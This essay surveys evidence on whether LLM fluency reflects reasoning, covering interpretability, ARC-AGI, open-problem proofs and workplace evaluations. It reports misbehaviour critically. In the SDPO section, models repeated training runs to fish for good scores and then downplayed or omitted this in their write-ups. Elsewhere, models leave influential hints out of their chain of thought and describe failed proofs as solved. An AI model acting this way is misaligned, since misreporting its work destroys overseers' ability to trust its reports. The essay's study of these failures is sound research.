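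All this evidence comes from people who learned to reason before their injury, and most of them learned with the help of language. Fedorenko and colleagues report that deaf children who grow up with little access to any language still learn mathematics and form complex ideas about the world, though some kinds of reasoning develop late. Language therefore seems to help people learn to reason, even if adults can reason without it. It may still be possible, then, for an LLM to learn to reason from text.

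### Formal and functional competence

Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023), in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, applied the human findings to AI. They divided skill with language into two parts:

- **Formal competence** is getting the form of language right. It includes knowing that "the keys to the cabinet *are* on the table" is correct even though "cabinet" is singular, and that English allows "a beautiful five days in New York" but not "a days".
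- **Functional competence** is using language to do things in the world. It draws on logic, knowledge of facts, keeping track of a situation, and working out what other people think and want.

"Dissociating language and thought in large language models" calls it the "good at language -> good at thought" fallacy to infer that a model reasons well because it uses language well. The paper also warns against the opposite mistake of concluding that a model knows little about language because it is bad at sums.

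In the 2024 version of the paper, Mahowald and colleagues judged that LLMs were close to human level at formal competence in English but patchy at functional competence. GPT-2 was already writing grammatical sentences in 2019, though they often made little sense. GPT-4 could multiply small numbers but not large ones. Some models wrote things like "Arthur doesn't own a dog. The dog is brown," which is grammatical but contradictory. Mahowald and colleagues thought a model could learn formal competence just by predicting words, but would probably need further training or extra components for functional competence.

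### What training on reasoning changed

Developers soon added that further training. The clearest public account is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by the Chinese company DeepSeek. The company started with a model trained only to predict text, gave it problems with checkable answers, and rewarded it mainly for getting them right, without showing it examples of good reasoning. On a mathematics contest for American high-school students, the model's success rate on a single attempt rose from about 16% to more than 70%. It also learned to write long solutions in which it checked and corrected its own work.

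Meanwhile, its prose got worse. Its workings were hard to read and switched between languages partway through, and DeepSeek had to train the model further to make them readable. The model's reasoning had improved while its fluency declined, which would be hard to explain if the two were a single skill.

The gain may partly have come from making existing abilities reliable. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yang Yue and colleagues gave models hundreds of attempts at each problem. With that many attempts, models that had only learned to predict text solved at least as many problems as the versions trained to reason. A model that solves a problem on only 2% of attempts has a

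1 − 0.98²⁵⁶ ≈ 99%

chance of solving it at least once in 256. Anyone who asked it once would conclude that it couldn't do the problem. If this holds generally, learning to predict text does bring some reasoning with it, but in a form too unreliable to be much use until further training draws it out.

Mahowald and colleagues' assessment of what LLMs can do is now badly out of date. Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, as Mowshowitz reports, and a model that can do that is not patchy at formal reasoning. Their explanation has held up better, because GPT-4 and its successors all write good English, and much of the later improvement in reasoning came from training aimed at reasoning.

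### World models, plans and shared concepts

An LLM could give the right answers by reasoning or by some shortcut, and researchers can look for the difference in its internal activity. An early success came from studying Othello-GPT, a small network that Kenneth Li and colleagues described in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). They trained it on lists of moves from the board game Othello, such as "E3, D3, C4", without any information about the board or the rules. It learned to predict legal moves almost perfectly. Othello has four possible opening moves, and the network did just as well when they removed every game beginning with one of them from its training, so it hadn't just memorised games.

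Li and colleagues found that they could read the positions of the Othello pieces from the network's internal activity. When they altered that activity so that it represented a piece as black instead of white, the network began predicting moves that were legal on the altered board. The network was therefore using its internal representation of the board to predict moves. This is a counterexample to the claim that a system trained only on sequences of symbols can learn nothing about what the symbols describe, though Othello has just 64 squares and strict rules.

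Other networks predict well without learning the rules that produce their data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network on simulated planetary orbits, and it predicted the planets' next positions very accurately. When they trained it a little further to predict the forces acting on the planets, its answers implied nonsensical laws of gravity, a different one for each set of solar systems. Good prediction alone therefore isn't enough to show that a model has learned how its subject works.

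Chatbots are much harder to examine than either of these networks. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, produced particular answers. Three of their findings bear on reasoning:

- **Intermediate steps.** When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, it first activated a representation of Texas and then answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced Texas with California inside the model, it answered "Sacramento".
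- **Planning ahead.** The model had to write a second line to rhyme with "grab it". Before it wrote the first word of that line, "rabbit" was already active inside it as a possible ending. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", it wrote a different line that ended in "habit".
- **Concepts shared across languages.** When it had to give the opposite of "small" in English, French or Chinese, the same internal features represented smallness and oppositeness, and separate ones chose the language of the reply.

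In each case the researchers changed the model's internal activity and its answer changed as they expected, which is better evidence than a correct answer alone. The third finding also suggests that the model works out some answers in a form that isn't specific to any language. But Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so these examples show that the model can work this way but not how often it does.

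### Whether language and reasoning use separate parts of a model

Agüera y Arcas accepts that language is a separate faculty in people, but he told Musser that LLMs have no clean separation between linguistic and reasoning abilities. His argument that a system that masters language also gains the other mental abilities depends on something like this being true. Several groups have now tested LLMs for such a separation.

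Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, found circuits for ten tasks in five small models. A circuit is a small part of a model, usually under 5% of its connections, that can do a task almost as well as the whole model. Five tasks were formal, such as making a verb agree with its subject, and five were functional, such as remembering which box holds the apple. If models had a single language system, the formal circuits should have overlapped heavily. But a typical pair of formal circuits shared only 15% of their combined connections, compared with 11% for a formal and a functional circuit. The researchers did find weak support for a separation when they used one task's circuit to do another task, since formal circuits did better on formal tasks and functional circuits did better on functional ones.

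A larger study found much stronger support. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, tested six models, the largest of which was about fifteen times the size of the largest that Hanna and colleagues used. Their 46 tasks covered language, formal reasoning (mathematics, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task they wrote pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, and scored every neuron:

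score = (activity on the first problem − activity on the second) × effect of that neuron's activity on the answer

They disabled the top 0.1% of neurons for one task by giving them the activity they would have had on the other problem in the pair, and then measured how much accuracy fell on the remaining tasks:

| Neurons disabled | Fall in accuracy on other tasks of the same kind | Fall on tasks of different kinds |
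|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | Under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

A model without its language neurons made grammatical mistakes but mostly reasoned as before, while one without its physical-reasoning neurons drew wrong conclusions in good English. These patterns resemble those of two kinds of patient that neuroscientists have described. Han and colleagues suggest that the skills separate because a network that used the same neurons for everything would damage one skill whenever it learned another.

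The neurons might be responding to vocabulary, since physics problems mention objects and social ones mention feelings. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, tested this for arithmetic in five small models and found that the circuits used depended on the task and very little on the wording. The models used similar circuits to calculate "2 * 1 + 3" and "two times one plus three", although the two share no symbols. They used different circuits when they had to spell out "2 * 1 + 3" in words instead of calculating it.

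In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) report a contrary result from 11 LLMs and five models that also handle images. Disabling the neurons they had identified with mathematics often harmed reasoning about other people's beliefs more than disabling those they had identified with such beliefs. But they had chosen the neurons that were most active during each kind of task, whether or not that activity affected the answer. Hanna and colleagues warn that this method tends to pick out a few neurons that are extremely active all the time, and that disabling those harms nearly everything the model does. Han and colleagues' score accounts for the effect on the answer, so their result deserves more weight.

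But their method can also miss neurons that the model needs. A neuron that is equally active on 86 + 15 and 86 + 16 scores zero, even if the model can't add without it. So the study shows that separate neurons determine the answers to different kinds of problem, but the model may still use many of the same parts to read and prepare all of them. None of the six models had the heavy reasoning training that newer ones get, and nobody has published the same test on a model like GPT-6 Astra. Even so, the evidence is now clearly against Agüera y Arcas's claim that the two abilities can't be cleanly separated.

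### When the explanation doesn't match the reasoning

If a model produces its words and its answers partly by separate means, what it says about its reasoning could differ from what it did. Lindsey and colleagues found this when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway in the model estimated the size of the sum while another determined its last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the standard school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1, which it had learned to explain but had not used.

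People also give false explanations of their own choices. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers choosing among four identical pairs of stockings strongly favoured the pair on the right. They said they had chosen it for its quality, and none of them mentioned its position. A false explanation is therefore poor evidence that no reasoning took place, though it is a good reason not to treat a fluent explanation as a record of the reasoning.

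Models trained to reason write out their working before they answer, but that working can leave out something that influenced the answer. Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its working only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. When the models didn't mention the hint, they usually gave some other argument for the answer.

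In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Iván Arcuschin and colleagues looked for the same fault without planting hints. They asked models whether one thing was bigger or older than another, then swapped the two things and asked again. Models sometimes said yes both times and gave a plausible argument for each answer, though at least one answer had to be wrong. GPT-4o mini did this on 13% of question pairs, compared with 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned before answering. Contradictions this plain seem to become rare as models improve, though a model can answer consistently and still fail to mention a hint it relied on.

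Models' mathematical proofs show that good prose can accompany bad reasoning. For *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Ivo Petrov and colleagues had expert judges grade models' proofs on the problems of that spring's US Mathematical Olympiad. The best model earned 25% of the marks and the others less than 5%, yet the models' output consistently described the problems as solved. Four months later, unreleased models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score. Because the earlier proofs had read well, a reader who couldn't follow the mathematics would have had little chance of telling which set was sound.

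### How much fluency should count

Two abilities can use separate neurons and still nearly always occur together, as walking and talking do in adults. So the separation inside LLMs doesn't by itself make fluency weak evidence of reasoning. The strength of the evidence depends on how often systems that can't reason are fluent anyway. This is uncommon enough among people that judging a stranger by their conversation usually works, but it has been normal among LLMs. GPT-2 wrote grammatical English but did no better than chance on Han and colleagues' reasoning tasks, and almost every large model since then has written well, whatever its score in mathematics. Good prose is therefore very little help in identifying which models can reason.

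This applies most strongly to formal competence, the ability to write polished sentences. A sensible conversation also requires functional competence, so it is some evidence of reasoning.

Agüera y Arcas can still argue that one kind of training produced both skill with language and reasoning, and Yue and colleagues' results give this some support. If he is right, learning from text can be a route to general intelligence even though the two abilities end up in different parts of the network. But this claim is about how models come to reason, and it doesn't help a reader decide whether to believe a particular answer.

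## How well the systems handle new tasks and real work

Fluent prose is weak evidence that an LLM can reason, so researchers have to test the systems on problems unlike those in their training data. Such problems are hard to find because the training data includes much of the internet.

### Skill and the efficiency of learning it

In 2019 a program called OpenAI Five beat the world champions at Dota 2, a video game for teams of five. It had played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of the game, roughly 40,000 times the 10,000 hours that a dedicated professional might put in. François Chollet's distinction between general ability and skill, which training can buy, comes from *On the Measure of Intelligence*, published the same year. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Without its technicalities, his formula is roughly

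intelligence = average over tasks of (skill × difficulty of generalising) / (prior knowledge + experience)

Generalising is harder the more the test differs from the practice. If two people with the same background learn an unfamiliar card game to the same standard, one after 10 hands and the other after 1,000, the first counts as much more intelligent at that task.

Nobody can calculate this for a chatbot, because there is no agreed way to measure what it already knew. Chollet therefore wrote puzzles for which prior knowledge is little help. Each puzzle in his first set, ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2, released in November 2026, scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on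 its harder successor, according to ARC Prize. LLMs still need far more text than a child to learn language, but these puzzles test how quickly a system learns after training.

### A game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with turn-based games. In one, the player moves through a maze with guards and patrols, but nobody explains what the guards do, which moves are possible or how to win. The player has to try things, notice what changes, guess the goal and plan how to reach it.

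ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles. For each level, it calculated the median number of actions among the people who finished. A system's score depends on finishing levels and on how many actions it uses. If the median person needed 40 actions, a system that needs 400 gets much less credit than one that needs 40.

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets a model keep whatever notes it chooses during a game, and 99.9% with a harness that also preserves its hidden reasoning. In a run with the second harness, it used an average of 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human median.

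ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". Astra used fewer actions than people at these games, but it was much less cost-efficient. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, enough to pay people for about 1,470 attempts at a game.

ARC Prize said when it launched the games that even a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, so it wasn't changing its standard when it refused to call Astra AGI. The games always respond to an action in the same way and have a fixed goal, and neither is true of a job like running a school.

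A second reason for caution is that experience lowers the score in Chollet's own formula. The score of OpenAI's best model rose from 7.78% in July to 99.95% in September, according to ARC Prize's table of results. Astra may have become much better at exploring anything unfamiliar, or it may have practised on many similar games in training, and outsiders can't tell how much each contributed. Skill at the earlier puzzles doesn't guarantee skill at the games. Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3.

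### Where the ability lies

A gap of 37 points between harnesses might suggest that the software around Astra did much of the work. ARC Prize ran Astra with different amounts of reasoning, and the results help to explain the gap:

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
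| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

When the harness discarded Astra's reasoning, more reasoning usually helped a great deal, perhaps because Astra had to work out the same things repeatedly. When the harness kept it, the amount of reasoning hardly mattered. Oddly, under the standard harness, Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little. This may be because a model that can't reason in private writes more of its reasoning in its notes, which are kept.

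Keeping the reasoning isn't enough by itself. A similar change raised the score of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, from 13.3% to only 38.3% on the public games, according to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026). If the harness supplied the ability, Sol should have done about as well as Astra. The harness that preserves reasoning contains no hints about any particular game, so it is closer to a memory aid than to instruction. If it included hints, such as a warning to watch out for guards, part of the result would be due to the harness.

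Astra also depends on writing out its thoughts. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested it without written reasoning and estimated that it succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person 15 to 40 minutes, with a plausible range of 8 minutes to an hour. With written reasoning and tools, it can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The two estimates come from different sets of tasks, so the ratio between them means little, but the difference is too big for that to explain. People also depend on paper for long calculations, but most can remember what they were thinking a minute ago without it, while Astra needs the right software to do that.

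### Proofs of open problems

Proofs of open mathematical problems are the strongest evidence that a system can go beyond its training data. About 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to find OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026). If all the agents worked throughout, that is about 880,000 hours, or 100 years, of work. The agents proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds even when the outside force on the fluid is smooth. An unreleased model made the discovery, and Astra only helped to verify it.

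The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work he was doing with Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. The theorem is proved either way, but the dispute affects what the proof shows about the agents' abilities. If the method came from people, the agents showed great skill in carrying out an idea but less ability to come up with one.

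The second case doesn't have this problem. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C" can all hold at once, given n statements that are each true or false. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ steps. Most experts accepted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which every method needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case, for some fixed c greater than zero. In October 2026 OpenAI's and Anthropic's models each refuted it. Anthropic reports in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) that an internal version of Claude found the core of the company's algorithm on October 16 with no human input. The exponent in that algorithm's running time becomes an ever smaller fraction of n as n grows. OpenAI's refutation came with a machine-checked proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

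This result is hard to explain as imitation. Many published papers assumed the hypothesis was true, so a system that only recombined what it had read would have tended towards the wrong answer. The result is strong evidence against the claim that LLMs must fail on truly new problems.

The proofs are weaker evidence of breadth. In mathematics, a system can try an enormous number of ideas and discard the bad ones, because a program can check each step. Few other kinds of work allow this. Agents can't, for example, try ten thousand ways of negotiating with the same supplier. But unlike Deep Blue, the models that produced the proofs belong to families that also write legal briefs and programs. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics. Other tests are needed to measure how well such models do when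 a machine can't check the answer.

### Trying to automate a research organisation

Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tasks that staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. A model has to gather the background, use the right tools and produce something Epoch could use. People then grade the result by the standard they apply to colleagues. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) summarises the October round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%.

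Newer models took the test in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although they score about the same on Epoch's scale of benchmark results. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. On the research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

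Most well-educated adults wouldn't meet Epoch's standard either, so these results don't show that the models lack general intelligence at an ordinary level. But they show that a model's benchmark score is a poor guide to how much of a job it can take over. The models' preference for their own work may be the most serious fault, because a model that can't recognise better work needs somebody else to check everything it does.

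The models rank differently on other collections of professional tasks. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, biology and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall despite doing badly at software engineering. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had a similar weakness. It scored a record 170 for mathematics on Epoch's scales, but its 164 for software engineering was below Fable 5.1's 167 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's best model is more capable at every kind of work, so a company choosing between them needs to test them on its own.

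### Choosing experiments and finding new methods

Research requires people to form new ideas and notice when they are wrong. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether models could do this without help. Human researchers had recently invented SDPO, a training method in which a model teaches itself from its mistakes. Owen and Bye gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the SDPO paper, the problem that SDPO solves. Each model had to invent a method that beat a strong existing one, with 3,000 hours of AI chip time and no internet access.

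Fable 5 produced no real improvement. Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. The figure drops to 15% after accounting for the slowdown and excluding gains that came from breaking the spirit of the task. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods.

Both models made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a good score. Fable 5 described the repeats in its reasoning as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", then mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol didn't mention them at all. When Owen and Bye tried newer models that had probably been trained on the SDPO paper, they also fell short of the original result. Part of the difficulty was evidently carrying out a good idea, as well as having one.

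SDPO is a demanding comparison because it is a published success, and most research projects fail. We don't know how often human researchers would match it from the same starting point, so we can't say whether 15% is worse than a typical researcher would do. The misleading write-ups are easier to judge, since a scientist who produced them would be in trouble.

AI did much better on TasteVal (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which used eight open-ended AI research tasks. The person or model being tested designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while the same coding agent did the programming for everyone. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts, so it would need about 43 hours on a chip to reach a result that took the best expert 100. The models' efficiency had doubled roughly every three months since December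 2025, which implies that the best model was then less than a third as efficient as the best expert.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a similarly named test, gave a less favourable result. It showed models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The researchers agreed with one another an estimated 77% of the time. The two tests' results may differ partly because Fable 5 is older than Opus 5.5. Models may also be better at learning from each result before choosing the next experiment, as TasteVal allows, than at judging proposals with no results to go on, as TASTE requires. The researchers' preferences could also be wrong, since nobody has carried out all the proposals to see which turn out best.

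METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found a similar weakness. It asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Yet AI seems to be speeding up research at the companies that build it. METR's staff studied Anthropic from the inside and estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the difference (summarised in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of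 the evidence the assessors found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate.

These findings are compatible. If AI did half of the work in almost no time and people did the other half at their old speed, research would go twice as fast even though no model could complete a project alone. A doubling in speed is therefore good evidence that the models are useful, but weaker evidence that they could replace the researchers who choose the questions.

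### How long a task a model can finish

A model that can do a job once may fail at it the next time. METR measures this with a "time horizon", which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. Its staff pay skilled professionals to do a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and record how long they take. They then run each model on the same tasks and fit a curve to its results:

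chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon (the task length at which the model succeeds half the time), and k controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, and the model usually finishes them much faster than a person would.

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's figures for GPT-5, which put its success rate at 50% on tasks that take a person 2 hours 17 minutes and 80% on tasks that take 25 minutes. These give a k of about 0.8. On that curve, GPT-5 had roughly a one in four chance of completing a task that takes a person eight hours, and it would reach 99% only on tasks lasting about half a minute. METR doesn't publish a 99% figure because measuring it would take a great many very short tasks, but that is the figure that matters to somebody who needs to rely on a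 model without checking its work.

By February 2026 the leading model was Claude Opus 4.6, with estimates of 14 hours 30 minutes at 50% and 1 hour 3 minutes at 80%. The first figure had grown more than sixfold since GPT-5 and the second only two and a half times. This suggests that reliability was improving more slowly than the length of task a model could complete half the time, but the estimates are uncertain. The next month METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistical model that had inflated recent 50% figures, and cut some of them by 20%. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the corrected figure for Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had too few long tasks to make a more precise estimate.

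Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reported that with longer tasks in the set, GPT-6 Astra could finish work that takes a person about a week, and that the length of task AI could complete was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, had expected AI to complete tasks that take a person about 24 hours by the end of the year, and had given only a one in five chance of more than 40 hours.

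The trend in METR's time horizons is more trustworthy than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to account for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time moved by less than 10%, while a plausible error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Equal multiples of the time horizon also don't represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

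A 50% horizon also doesn't show what kind of failure to expect. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR. Trying again helps only with the mixed third. GPT-5 seems to have lacked some ability needed for each task it always failed, which fits uneven abilities better than general carelessness.

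Tasks inside companies are messier than METR's, which have clear instructions and automatic scoring. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimated METR-style horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about their own employees' use of AI. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam derived the estimates from the models' benchmark scores instead of direct measurements, so the exact ratios are not very reliable. But METR has also found that models do much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it, which suggests that automatically scored tasks overstate how well models do real work.

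### Learning that lasts

The people in METR's comparison are like new employees, with the skills for the job but no knowledge of the company. After a year, an employee has learned which customers complain, which reports nobody reads and which shortcuts cause trouble. An LLM normally doesn't change after training ends. It can learn a lot during a task, but it loses what it has learned unless the software around it keeps a record. Researchers use the term "continual learning" for lasting learning from experience after training.

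Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3 shows how good temporary learning has become. According to ARC Prize, Astra invented a shorthand for each game, with notes such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for changes to parts of a machine. But the score measures only learning within each game. To test for lasting learning, researchers could give a system a hundred games in a row and see whether it gets quicker at later ones.

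Training a model while people use it would let it keep learning, but it can also make the model forget what it learned before. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed this in 1989 when they taught a small network to add one to other numbers, then to add two. As it learned the second set of sums, it rapidly forgot the first. The network stored both sets in the same adjustable numbers, so changing them for the second set disrupted the first. Larger networks and mixed training data reduce this problem but don't remove it.

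In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues had a model write study notes on a passage and then train on them. It later answered 47% of questions about the passage correctly without seeing it again, up from about 33%. But after a series of such updates, it got worse at questions on the earlier passages. The model was small, so the result shows that lasting learning is possible, but not how well a leading developer could now make it work.

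Commercial chatbots mostly manage without learning from experience by searching saved notes. This is little help with skills that people can't put into words, like sensing from a customer's emails that the customer is about to leave. Developers also replace the models often, and can use problems with one version to improve the next. OpenAI released GPT-6, GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 within eleven weeks. A series of models can therefore improve with experience even if no single model does. But a new version still won't have learned how a particular office works unless somebody trains it on that office's records.

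How much this counts against general intelligence depends on the definition. GPT-5 got zero for storing new memories in the ten-ability score, and Sutton thinks an agent should never stop learning. By Chollet's definition, a system that masters an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than a person has shown the ability that matters, even if it has to relearn the game the next day. For an employer, memory between jobs matters less if a model can finish a week's work in one go than if it can manage only an hour's.

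### What an eight-year-old can do

Nobody seems to have tested Toby Walsh's prediction by comparing Astra with eight-year-olds. The closest attempt is *BabyVision* (2026), in which Liang Chen and colleagues gave models 388 picture questions that need almost no knowledge, such as following one line through a tangle. The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7%, which was worse than six-year-olds and well below the adult average of 94.1%. That was in January, several generations of models ago, but the same model could already answer graduate-level science questions, so Walsh was describing a real pattern.

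Chollet likewise meant the ARC puzzles to be easy for people and hard for machines. Models have now caught up with people on all three versions. Anyone who cites a particular childish mistake as proof that LLMs can't be generally intelligent should therefore expect a later model to avoid it. But people keep finding new mistakes of this kind, and according to Mowshowitz, this is why the writer Ethan Mollick calls Claude Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI."

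Searching for failures is a bad way to learn how common they are. A fairer test would choose the tasks before anyone knew which ones the model would fail, perhaps by drawing 1,000 at random from what eight-year-olds do at school and at home. If Astra managed 995, Walsh would have been right and would have five failures as examples, but Astra would probably still be more reliable than the children. If it managed 700, the failures would be too common to dismiss as blind spots. Many of the tasks would be physical, such as tying laces, catching balls and pouring milk, so the testers would first have to decide whether a chatbot needs a body to pass.
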